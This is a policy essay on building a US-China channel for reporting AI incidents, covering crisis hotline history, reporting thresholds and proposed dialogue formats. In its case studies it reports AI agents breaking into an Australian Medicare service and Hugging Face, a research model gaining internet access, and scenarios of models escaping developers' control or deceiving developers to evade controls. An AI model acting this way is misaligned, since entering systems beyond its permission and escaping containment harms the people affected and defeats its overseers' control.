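Two crisis lines already connect the governments. The line between the leaders dates from 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link between the defense ministries dates from 2008. Neither would have been much use in the port case. Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, point out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the defense line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

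The lines have also failed in crises where shorter notice would not have helped. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take President Bill Clinton's call, according to War on the Rocks. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on Hainan Island. President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang without success, a former official told The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

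Accounts of the 2001 incident differ in detail. Pacific Forum (2022), a Honolulu think tank, reports that China's silence lasted 24 hours and finds that the leaders' hotline was not used. War on the Rocks reports that the Chinese foreign ministry answered the American ambassador after 12 hours. Either way, the equipment was not to blame, because even an ambassador already in Beijing could not get a prompt answer.

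The defense line did not change the pattern. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, then an adviser at the Pentagon, in an Associated Press report carried by Setopati. Officials spoke roughly a day later. According to Karson and Koh, China also left the line dormant in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. Beijing never formally suspended the line, but it canceled several related military talks in protest, which made the line unusable in practice. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked within hours to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Wei declined, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

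The one encouraging case came in 2020, when Pentagon officials learned that the Chinese military seriously feared a surprise American attack. General Mark Milley, the top US officer, reportedly used the defense line to assure his counterpart that none was coming. Ruhl cites this as evidence that hotlines can calm a crisis, but concedes that governments keep most such calls secret, so outsiders know more about the failures than the successes. China also had good reason to listen in 2020, because the call was about its own fear. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, Beijing was angry or embarrassed, and the Americans wanted to explain or complain.

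Analysts explain the silences differently. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* argues that they are calculated. China has repeatedly avoided using its line with the Philippines, even when a call might have lowered the risk, yet it has agreed to set up a naval line with Vietnam. Given this selectivity, China is presumably able to use hotlines when it wants to. On this reading, silence signals displeasure or a willingness to let the other side worry. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes a similar habit of suspending crisis channels that goes back to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–1996.

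Another explanation is that Chinese officers who answer a call about a collision cannot discuss it until senior leaders give them a position. David Sedney, who negotiated the defense line for the Pentagon, recalled in the Associated Press report that the Chinese picked up American test calls but were "very reluctant to use it in any substantive purpose". His account fits this explanation, as do the delays of 12 to 24 hours, which is about how long leaders might take to decide on a position. But an operator's lack of authority cannot explain why Wei himself refused Austin's call.

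Chinese distrust of American motives may also play a part. The Christian Science Monitor describes Beijing as suspicious of how Washington uses hotlines. If Chinese leaders believe a hotline makes American patrols near their coast safer and therefore more frequent, they have little reason to make it work well.

These explanations have different implications for an AI channel. Distrust about patrols hardly applies to a runaway program in a port. Both sides could fix a lack of authority by letting technical staff answer a defined list of questions without asking their superiors. There is no similar fix for deliberate silence, and a new line would also go unanswered in any incident that humiliated one side. The cases of 1999, 2022 and 2023 suggest that this will happen sometimes, so the channel needs to be of some use even when nobody replies.

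### Three ways to build it

Ruhl's preferred name, "AI hotline", suggests a separate line with its own staff and rules, as do the September texts. The two sides could make it as fast as they liked and staff it with people who know the subject. Its main weakness is lack of use. Serious AI incidents may be months apart, and staff may forget how to run the equipment in between.

Ruhl also offers an easier alternative, adding AI to the existing lines by written agreement. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents over their hotline and to warn of planned missile launches. An "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" would do the same for AI, and it could also require notice of major training runs or new AI-enabled weapons. The accident clause would require little beyond signing the agreement, but the 48 hours' notice, the missing technical expertise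 and the habit of silence would remain. The advance notices would require both countries to give up much more secrecy. Ruhl justified them by pointing to a US order that made companies report to their own government, but Trump revoked that order on returning to office.

Karson and Koh want to set up the channel at a lower level, with civilian technical staff. Its use would be voluntary, and the two sides would share only facts about incidents, without arguing over blame or exchanging intelligence. It would exclude clearly hostile acts by either state. They propose three tiers of use, each with its own procedure. On the American side, the State Department could lead, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models and deals with the companies that make them. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace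 Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator, or the CAC could lead. They base the staffing on the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy. The AI channel could have a diplomat as director and a deputy from CAISI.

This proposal best addresses the record, because engineers would share facts before leaders had to take a position. But the channel may be less removed from politics than Karson and Koh hope. They value the CAC partly because it is close to senior leaders, so a warning would not have to pass up the chain of command. An agency that close to the leaders is also likely to stop responding when they do. A purely technical contact would not be enough if the incident looked like an attack, because engineers cannot call off a military response. The two sides would therefore need a rule for passing an alert from the technical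 staff to the leaders' line within a set time.

Sun Chenghao recommends designated contacts, emergency procedures and an agreed classification of incidents, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Karson and Koh would base a common notification form on existing catalogs of AI incidents, including one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They also want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the line in working order. Kelly and colleagues likewise write, in the full title of their article, that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Jamestown advises keeping lines streamlined and specific to one context.

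Sedney's counterparts picked up, but the line still failed, so drills should test more than whether someone answers. In a better drill, one side would send a realistic but harmless case without notice, ask three technical questions and record how long the other side takes to give a substantive answer. If it took a day, both sides would know before a crisis that the duty officer lacked authority. Exchanging reports of small, real incidents every month would test the same thing with less staging.

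### What the military memorandum would cover

The September summit also produced a plan for a military memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the Chinese summary was one page long and gave few details, so the memorandum's scope is partly a guess. It would presumably cover dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft, and therefore stray drones as well as piloted planes. If the cargo ship story is accurate, American officers would also have had to explain the boarding over this crisis line.

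The memorandum almost certainly would not cover companies. It would therefore miss incidents that begin with people no defense ministry commands, such as a model escaping from a private laboratory, criminals stealing model weights or an automated attack on a bank. Neither government has said that the text will mention AI, so officers might report a drone's position and course without saying that software had chosen them. The other side would need to know this to judge whether the danger was over.

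Some incidents would not fit neatly under either agreement. An agent from a civilian company might disable a network that both a port and a navy depend on. The navy would treat this as a possible attack and, if it called at all, would use the military line, while the explanation would arrive at a civilian office. Ruhl's single line for civilian and military systems would avoid the problem. With two lines, the simplest remedy is a standing instruction for each office to pass every alert to the other immediately.

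### Objections and replies

Critics mainly doubt that Beijing will answer. According to Lim and Kok, Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore considers the channel readily achievable as a confidence-building measure but questions whether the two countries will use it effectively. Ruhl accepts Beijing's record of not answering but argues that a poor culture of crisis communication is a reason to practice more. That argument is weak if Beijing's silence is deliberate, since practice would not change the motive.

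A better reply is that an alert is useful even if nobody replies, whereas Clinton and Austin, whose calls went unanswered, wanted a conversation. Engineers who receive a written warning with network addresses can block those addresses even if their leaders refuse to talk. The channel is therefore more robust for warning than for negotiation. It would still fail where the sender needs help, for instance to shut down servers on the other side's territory.

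A government could also use the channel to lie. After a deliberate cyberattack, it could blame a malfunctioning agent and gain a few hours while the other side held back. Karson and Koh would exclude attribution and hostile state acts from the channel, but that does not help at the start of an incident, when it is unclear whether a state acted deliberately. Technical details help more, because defenders can check within hours whether the traffic comes from the addresses in the message and whether it stops when the sender claims to have stopped it. A false alert would also discredit the sender's next one. A government can already tell the same lie by telephone or on television, with fewer facts to check. Because an alert could be false, it should never oblige the receiver to delay its defense.

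Every useful warning reveals something about the sender that a rival could exploit, such as a hole in its networks, an ability of its models or the reach of its surveillance. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would start by sharing limited technical information that exposes no sensitive details. A voluntary channel allows this because each side decides what to send, but either side could also withhold the most important incidents without the other knowing. Inspections could not establish whether a government had withheld an incident or failed to notice it, especially since, as Karson and Koh admit, both countries' own systems for reporting incidents are underdeveloped.

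American officials also worry that China will demand something in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh reply that a government that fears the same accidents has no reason to use the channel as leverage. They see signs of this fear in Xi's repeated calls for better warning and emergency response, and in China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Events since then mildly support their argument, though a crisis over Taiwan would be a much harder test. Beijing stayed in the AI talks after three American agencies accused six Chinese companies on September 8 of illicitly copying American models, and after Washington tightened chip restrictions on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

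Harjani's other complaint, that the plan leaves out the private sector, may be the most serious in practice. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Incidents like this begin on company computers, and only the company can say what its agents were doing. OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, told Chen's program that he had discussed a kind of "red phone" between the two countries, so at least one large developer favors the idea. But a developer must also be willing to report its own accident to a government that may pass the news to Beijing, and to do so before it knows how bad the accident is.

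## Deciding which AI incidents to report

A developer can report an accident early only if it knows which accidents count. Neither government has published a threshold, though Bessent has given a few hints. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that the talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups that use AI for cyber or biological attacks. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), the American proposal would cover incidents that "could affect national security". Almost any large software failure could meet that standard, so it would not help a duty officer much in deciding what to report.

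If the reporting threshold is too low, the line will carry several messages a week about minor failures. The staff who receive them will start to skim, and each message will still reveal some of the sender's secrets. A threshold that is too high will lead the sender to wait for proof of damage, giving a self-copying agent days to spread.

Governments struggle to decide which incidents to report even within their own countries. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, the United States still had no settled definition of which incidents were serious enough to report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

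### Eight criteria for an international alarm

The most detailed attempt to set a threshold for when any AI incident needs an international response is *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the nonprofits Arcadia Impact and The Future Society. They started from the rules of fields with long experience of emergencies, such as public health, nuclear safety and finance, and from the AI laws of the European Union and California. They collected 27 features of an incident that might matter, and kept only those that bear on the decision, have a precedent elsewhere and could realistically be judged by an official at the time. This produced eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order.

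1. Did AI help to cause the event? If not, the assessor discards it.
2. Do existing rules exclude the field, as many do for military systems? If so, the assessor discards it too.
3. Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did a developer lose control of a system? Any of these calls for escalation at once, before anyone confirms harm.
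4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require other countries to act?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in another?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

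The assessor chooses one of three outcomes for each incident. "Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate, as when severe harm spreads across borders. "Alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and is the usual outcome for a near miss. The assessor discards all other incidents. The third criterion follows the World Health Organization's rules, which require a report for even a single case of smallpox.

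Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, classifying five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a cyberespionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code. They worked less well on harms that build up slowly, such as the psychological effects of chatbots. The team classified these as "escalate" only after grouping many cases together, and even the grouped cases did not reach level 4 in any category of harm.

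Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might have judged some of the incidents differently. They want officials and companies to test the criteria in exercises. They concede that any severity scale involves value judgments, because it ranks deaths, distress and lost money against one another. They also acknowledge that such a scale works best for harms that are easy to count.

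In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary for general readers, Gomez and Machado stress that good triggers are not enough, because triggers depend on agreed definitions and on who holds which data at each stage of an incident. For example, a rule about stolen model weights is useless if the only company that could detect the theft is not looking for it.

### Proposals written for the two countries

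*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* is a short, undated memo with no named author. It was probably written in 2025, because it mentions both the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI that June, and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions founded that February. The memo is unusually specific, but because it has no known institution behind it, it offers little evidence of what either government might accept.

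One proposal would have governments report an incident in which an AI system kills or seriously harms more than one person, causes losses above $200,000, or seriously breaches or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. The report would be due within 48 hours of the incident and would describe the model, the failure, its effects, whether the system was contained and what would happen next. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, on the theory that people admit failures more readily when they do not expect punishment.

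These thresholds are too low for an emergency line. A single self-driving car crash could meet the first, and a faulty software update at one midsized company could meet the second. As Gomez and colleagues point out, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, goes to the other extreme. Its thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, which is 5,000 times the memo's figure for losses. The EU's rules for banks fall in between, with several moderate criteria such as 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more than 24 hours.

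The 48-hour window is also too long for a warning about an agent that is still spreading, and probably too short for a full account of what went wrong. Two deadlines would work better, with a first warning due within a few hours and the details within several days. The memo's plan for a joint group of developers to review the reports is even less realistic, because competing companies would have to study one another's failures.

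Karson and Koh define an AI incident without a numerical threshold, as a discrete event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. "Endangers" is a better test than the memo's because it permits a warning before anyone gets hurt. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model's gradual decline in performance, and would also exclude most of the psychological harm that Gomez and colleagues want to include.

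Karson and Koh are right to exclude slow problems from an emergency line, because a warning within hours would not help with them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists other uses for incident reports, such as discovering new risks and estimating them for insurers. Reports for those purposes can wait for routine exchanges between the two governments.

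### Five kinds of incident

A list of incident types would be easier to apply than a loss threshold, since nobody knows the losses in the first hours of an incident. The table lists five types that the two governments could start with.

| Incident | Who would probably know first | What a warning would let the other side do |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent enters foreign systems | The developer, if it monitors its agents closely; otherwise the victim | Block the agent, check what it read or changed, and consider that it may be an accident |
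| A model spreads beyond its developer's control | The developer, or a cloud company whose servers the model is using | Find and shut down copies on its own territory |
| Someone steals model weights | The developer or an intelligence agency | Watch for groups that try to run or sell the model, and prepare for attacks with it |
| A military system malfunctions | The unit that operates it | Keep ships and aircraft clear, and hold fire while the operator regains control |
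| Criminals attack with the help of AI | The victim, or the company whose model they are using | Fix the same weakness at home, and look for servers or suspects on its territory |

The second type is hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers give up control on the day of release, so the spread of copies is not an incident. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. Bessent told Axios that they are 80 to 90 percent as powerful as American ones and come without guardrails. For open models, the trigger for a report would have to be evidence of a specific danger, such as a criminal group using one to disable hospitals.

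The first company to learn of an incident may also be outside the country it affects. According to Brown, Bessent mentioned a case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American company. The Chinese government would have wanted to know at once, but the US government would have had little reason to tell it without a rule that applied to both countries.

A country that warns a rival about stolen weights also alerts the rival's intelligence service that a valuable model is in circulation. The warning might still be worth sending if the thieves are criminals who could use the model against either country. Washington probably wouldn't send one if it suspected Chinese intelligence of the theft, and Karson and Koh would limit the channel to theft by third parties.

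Military cases fit worst into the existing schemes. The second criterion of Gomez and colleagues keeps the law's existing exclusions, and in their test it removed a case about AI targeting in Gaza. It would probably also remove the false report about the Chinese cargo ship, which Schuler (2026) describes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology industry is too absorbed in imaginary disasters to notice this real one.

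A list of malfunctions could also miss that case, because the software produced a wrong answer that people believed, without causing a crash or firing a weapon. The two militaries would need a separate reporting trigger for it, such as any operation against the other side's ships, aircraft or territory that began with an AI error. Once American aircraft were in the air, a short message would have been worth the embarrassment, because a Chinese crew or a nearby warship could have reacted to them.

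### Two OpenAI incidents

The Australian case shows how much reporting would depend on definitions. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered parts of a Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI discovered this in August and disclosed it in September. It happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

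The case clearly meets the first two criteria of Gomez and colleagues, because an AI agent caused the breach and the system was civilian. The third is difficult to judge because it depends on what counts as loss of control. The breach called for immediate escalation if a developer loses control whenever its agent breaks through a barrier unnoticed, but not if loss of control means that the developer tries to stop the system and fails.

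On the narrower reading, the assessor goes on to rate severity, which is low for this breach, and then applies the criterion for near misses. An agent that can get around one government's security can probably get around another's, so the criterion calls for an alert. An alert seems the better answer, since the Australians mainly needed information so they could check their logs and close the gap.

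The July break-in at Hugging Face could raise the rating under the fourth criterion. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disclosed it about a week later. If both incidents arose from the same flaw in how OpenAI trained or contained its agents, an assessor would judge them together, and two break-ins in two months look worse than one. But nobody could have made this connection in July, because OpenAI did not yet know about the earlier break-in.

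Neither proposal written for the two countries would clearly have covered the Medicare breach. The breach killed nobody and needed no large-scale response, and a statistics service barely counts as critical infrastructure. The 48-hour reporting window would also have closed about two months before OpenAI noticed the breach.

If the portal had belonged to China's health insurance system, the breach would have been far more serious. Chinese security staff might have found the intrusion in July and traced it to a leading American AI company. If they had asked Washington, American officials would have truthfully replied that they knew nothing about it, but few people in Beijing would have believed them. So any unauthorized entry into the other country's government or infrastructure networks should be reportable, whatever the damage, and the reporting deadline should be counted from when the developer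 first suspects it.

In the second case, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The incident involved no known breach of a foreign system. The pause began on the day Bessent proposed the incident channel.

Since OpenAI could still stop the model, the third criterion probably does not apply, and without harm abroad the case is a near miss. Other developers could use the information to check their own barriers. However, a warning would have been riskier than in the Medicare case, because Beijing would have learned that a leading American laboratory's containment had a flaw and that its best models were not in use. Chinese engineers also had nothing to block. A note at the next routine exchange, after OpenAI had fixed the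 problem, would have been enough. If the model had contacted even one Chinese government server, the rule for foreign networks would have applied and the warning would have been urgent.

### Accidents that look like attacks

None of these triggers depends on whether anyone meant to cause harm. Gomez and colleagues rejected intent as a criterion because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours and do not need to know it to decide whether to raise the alarm. Health authorities likewise report an outbreak the same way whether it is natural or deliberate.

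Intent is harder to ignore when the two countries are rivals. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the espionage campaign that used Claude Code would qualify for immediate escalation, so in a bilateral channel Washington would be alerting the government it suspected. Karson and Koh exclude hostile state acts, but this would not prevent the problem in the first hours, when nobody knows who the intruder is.

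Both sides could reduce this problem by using the channel to ask questions as well as send warnings. Beijing could describe the activity it sees, list the addresses it comes from, and ask whether Washington recognizes the system. "We are checking with the company" would be a useful first reply if a full answer followed within hours. But if the activity were a deliberate attack, asking would tell the attacker that the victim had noticed.

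The political situation also affects how governments interpret an accident. An American AI agent in a Chinese port's network would probably seem like a crime or a mistake in a quiet month, but it would look like preparation for war during a blockade of Taiwan. The two governments could therefore agree to report more during a crisis, including unconfirmed intrusions. Getting officials to share anything would be hardest then, but a wrong guess about an intrusion could also do the most damage.

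### Whether either government would hear in time

A government can share only the incidents it knows about. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers are usually the only ones who can see the early signs of danger, and that they have the least incentive to report them, so they conclude that developers should be required to report to governments. A channel between governments can be voluntary, as both bilateral proposals suggest, but it will be of little use if companies can also choose what to tell their own governments.

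AI developers in the United States have few duties to report incidents. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up a voluntary, classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The main binding rule for AI developers is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

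Most of the law's categories cover only incidents that have caused harm. Gomez and colleagues write that even the theft of model weights is reportable only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, although the company that discovers a theft can rarely see what the thieves do next. They find one exception to the harm requirement, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. An AI agent's intrusion into a foreign portal would probably not be reportable if it hurt nobody.

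Chinese rules set shorter deadlines but focus on cybersecurity. Since November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour and most other network operators to do so within four hours. These deadlines work better for a company whose own network has been damaged than for a developer whose agent damages someone else's, because the developer may see nothing wrong on its own network.

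Outsiders can't easily judge how much Chinese developers tell their government about such cases. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60 percent of the American ones published detailed information on new threats involving their products, while none of the Chinese ones did. Chinese companies may tell officials more than they publish, but they may also know less about these threats. The essay *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk* notes that DeepSeek released the weights of its V3.2 model without any documented safety testing. It argues that Beijing already has the legal tools to make developers adopt safety policies.

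Under these two sets of rules, if an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese power company, the company would have an hour to tell the Chinese authorities, but the agent's developer in California might have no duty to tell anyone. The Chinese government could therefore be investigating an apparent American attack before any US official had heard of it.

The administration could narrow the gap without waiting for Congress. CAISI already has testing agreements with the major American developers, and it could add a promise to report, within a day, any suspected entry into foreign networks. Companies could refuse, but Bessent has said that the people who run the laboratories must accept responsibility for their models, and making this promise would be an easy way to do that.

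## A standing dialogue and the agencies that would run it

Rules for reporting incidents will need revising as models change, and the two governments can revise them together only if their officials meet regularly. The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 should provide those meetings. So far it consists of one session, a one-sentence mandate and a list of topics from the American side.

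### The mandate and the first session

As quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, both governments' texts set up the dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI. The mandate does not require the two sides to agree on anything, and the passage names no lead agency or members. The only date given is for the next exchange, "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese. The name is also unsettled. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but Beijing's text does not use it.

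The word "benefits" may matter more to Beijing than to Washington. Days after the summit, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Bessent, by contrast, has spoken mostly about AI's dangers.

The first session took place before the summit. In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Laurie Chen, Reuters, 2026) described the coming talks as the first official ones of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, with Bessent in the lead. The two sides ended up discussing AI in New York during their eighth round of trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts, two new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce.

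A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, as the leads for the two sides, had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Follow-up work would go through the same mechanism. At least in September, then, Beijing was treating AI as part of the trade talks.

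### Bessent's agenda

In a November 10 speech to the NCUSCR in New York, Bessent said the dialogue's purpose was to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarizes the text released by the Treasury, he expected the two sides to share what they had learned about testing advanced models ahead of release and about making sure that human judgment, not the technology, stays in charge. He also expected them to set up the incident channel, so that either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

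If the last phrase means that each country reports only on "its models", the channel would cover an American agent that breaks into a Chinese network, but perhaps not a criminal group that attacks both countries with a model from somewhere else. Bessent described a broader aim in September. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* quotes him as wanting common ground on the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state groups. The item on human judgment is vague and could cover a missile launch, a bank's lending software or a laboratory's decision to let a model train its successor.

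All three items are American expectations. Shi and Liu's (2026) report on the gala for China's official news agency, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, mentions the dialogue and its general purpose but not testing, human judgment or alerts. The omission may mean little, because this was a short article about a dinner, and Phoenix, a Hong Kong broadcaster with a large mainland audience, did report the alert channel and the exchange on testing (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能*, 2026). The lack of any Chinese counterpart to the list is more significant. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner, and in the remarks that Phoenix reported, he called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture but proposed no topics for the AI talks.

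### Whether the November round took place

In September, Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. In his November speech, he said that the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. A week later, on November 17, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming.

Neither government appears to have announced a separate AI session since then, and there is no published list of participants or statement of results. The leaders did discuss AI on November 19. The Chinese readout includes Xi's call for human control and a request from Trump for closer cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence", but Xinhua mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. In his CNBC interview the next day, Bessent listed the understanding on military AI among the trip's main achievements,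 but AsiaOne's report of the interview does not mention a round of the dialogue.

The two governments may regard the leaders' hour together as the November exchange, which would satisfy the wording of both September texts. Officials may also have met privately, or the round may have been postponed. The first possibility seems the most likely, since Bessent had tied the dialogue to the summit beforehand. It would also be the most discouraging, because a conversation between two presidents about Taiwan, trade and soybeans leaves no time to discuss testing methods. Trump also gave the talks few goals to pursue, since in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

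### A forum modeled on the maritime talks

A dialogue that depends on summits meets when presidents meet. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by IAPS, want a standing forum that meets regularly. It would have four functions:

1. agreeing on definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
2. sharing information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's domestic rules
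3. setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

The last of these could be the most useful, but it is not on Bessent's agenda. Suppose an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese port and both sides stopped it. Engineers would still need to work out how it got in, whether the first warning arrived in time and which field of the form confused the duty officer. That conversation may take weeks, so it doesn't belong on an emergency line.

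Under the plan, a coordinating group led by appointed representatives would supervise several subgroups, which the two governments would phase in. Technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists would take part, on both the civilian and military sides. For military AI in the physical world, such as drones and ships, Godek and Elmgren propose adapting the channels the two militaries already have.

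Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two defense ministries signed in January 1998. It sets up an annual meeting, working groups that meet between the annual meetings, and special meetings when one side has a particular concern, but it contains no rules for ships. Naval and air officers discuss how their crews should communicate and avoid accidents, and in recent years they have also reviewed how crews apply the 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air.

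Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that the two countries can sustain a dialogue on shared risks if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow, and both sides see some practical or strategic value in attending. The maritime talks meet all three conditions. Officers know roughly when they will next meet, they don't discuss who owns the South China Sea, and both navies want to avoid deadly collisions.

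The military dialogue has been interrupted repeatedly, however. China broke off military contacts after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999. In December 2020, its officers did not appear at a scheduled video meeting. The Americans complained in public, and the Chinese navy replied that Washington had tried to impose its own agenda. In August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Beijing canceled the maritime talks along with other military meetings. The maritime talks resumed in April 2024, only after Biden and Xi had agreed to restore military contacts.

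The two sides have found it easier to restart the forum than to keep it going. After the collision of April 2001, the worst incident in the forum's history, their officers met under the agreement in Guam that September to discuss how to prevent another. They could meet that soon because the agreement already provided for special meetings. An AI forum with an agreed format would have the same advantage after a break, though it would probably also have the same interruptions.

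It is unclear whether the meetings made the sea safer. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade. The talks were suspended for part of that time, so the figure does not prove that they are useless, but it fits the view that Chinese pilots were following a policy. Meetings between officers can reduce accidents, but they can do little about risks that one side takes on purpose.

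Some parts of the maritime model, such as annual meetings, working groups and a right to request a special session, would suit any technical subject, including AI. The 2020 dispute is also a good reason to settle each agenda jointly, which the two sides have yet to do with Bessent's list. Other parts do not carry over, because navies own their ships and can order captains to behave differently, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. Officers at the maritime talks also have shared international rules for avoiding collisions, and argue about how to apply them. AI officials have no such rules, which explains why Godek and Elmgren put definitions first. The forum could therefore produce little more than a glossary in its first year.

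### Talks that are not negotiations

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, July 2026) proposes a more modest plan, in which specialists from government agencies would meet often and share what they know about assessing and reducing AI risks. The two sides would not trade concessions. If the Chinese described a useful way to keep a model inside a test environment, the Americans could adopt or ignore it.

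The short list of subjects covers models that help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and models whose errors could cripple critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude chip export controls and Chinese access to American models. They would let the talks cover how to make open models safer, but they warn against pressing China to stop releasing them, since Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry.

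Their argument rests partly on how they read the human-control pledge. In their view, Biden and Xi negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but neither made his own restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought it wise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Technical talks could produce similar understandings without anyone having to bargain for them.

MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hopes for agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggested a crisis management mechanism with red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander judged that both ideas went beyond what the next phase of talks could reasonably produce.

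That judgment is now partly out of date. Two months later, the governments agreed in principle on an incident channel, a form of crisis management, though without red lines. But the channel still had no published rules after the Shenzhen summit, which is consistent with MacCarthy and Schonander's view that there is little trust to build on.

The two plans differ most over incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander would have each side contact the other outside the schedule when something urgent happens, "perhaps" with a commitment to do so. Godek and Elmgren want procedures, so the two sides would have to negotiate what an incident report includes and how quickly the recipient must acknowledge it. Exchanging practices alone cannot settle those details, but it works well for testing methods, where each side can learn from the other even without commitments. A sensible dialogue would negotiate incident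 procedures and only exchange practices on the rest.

### Who would face whom

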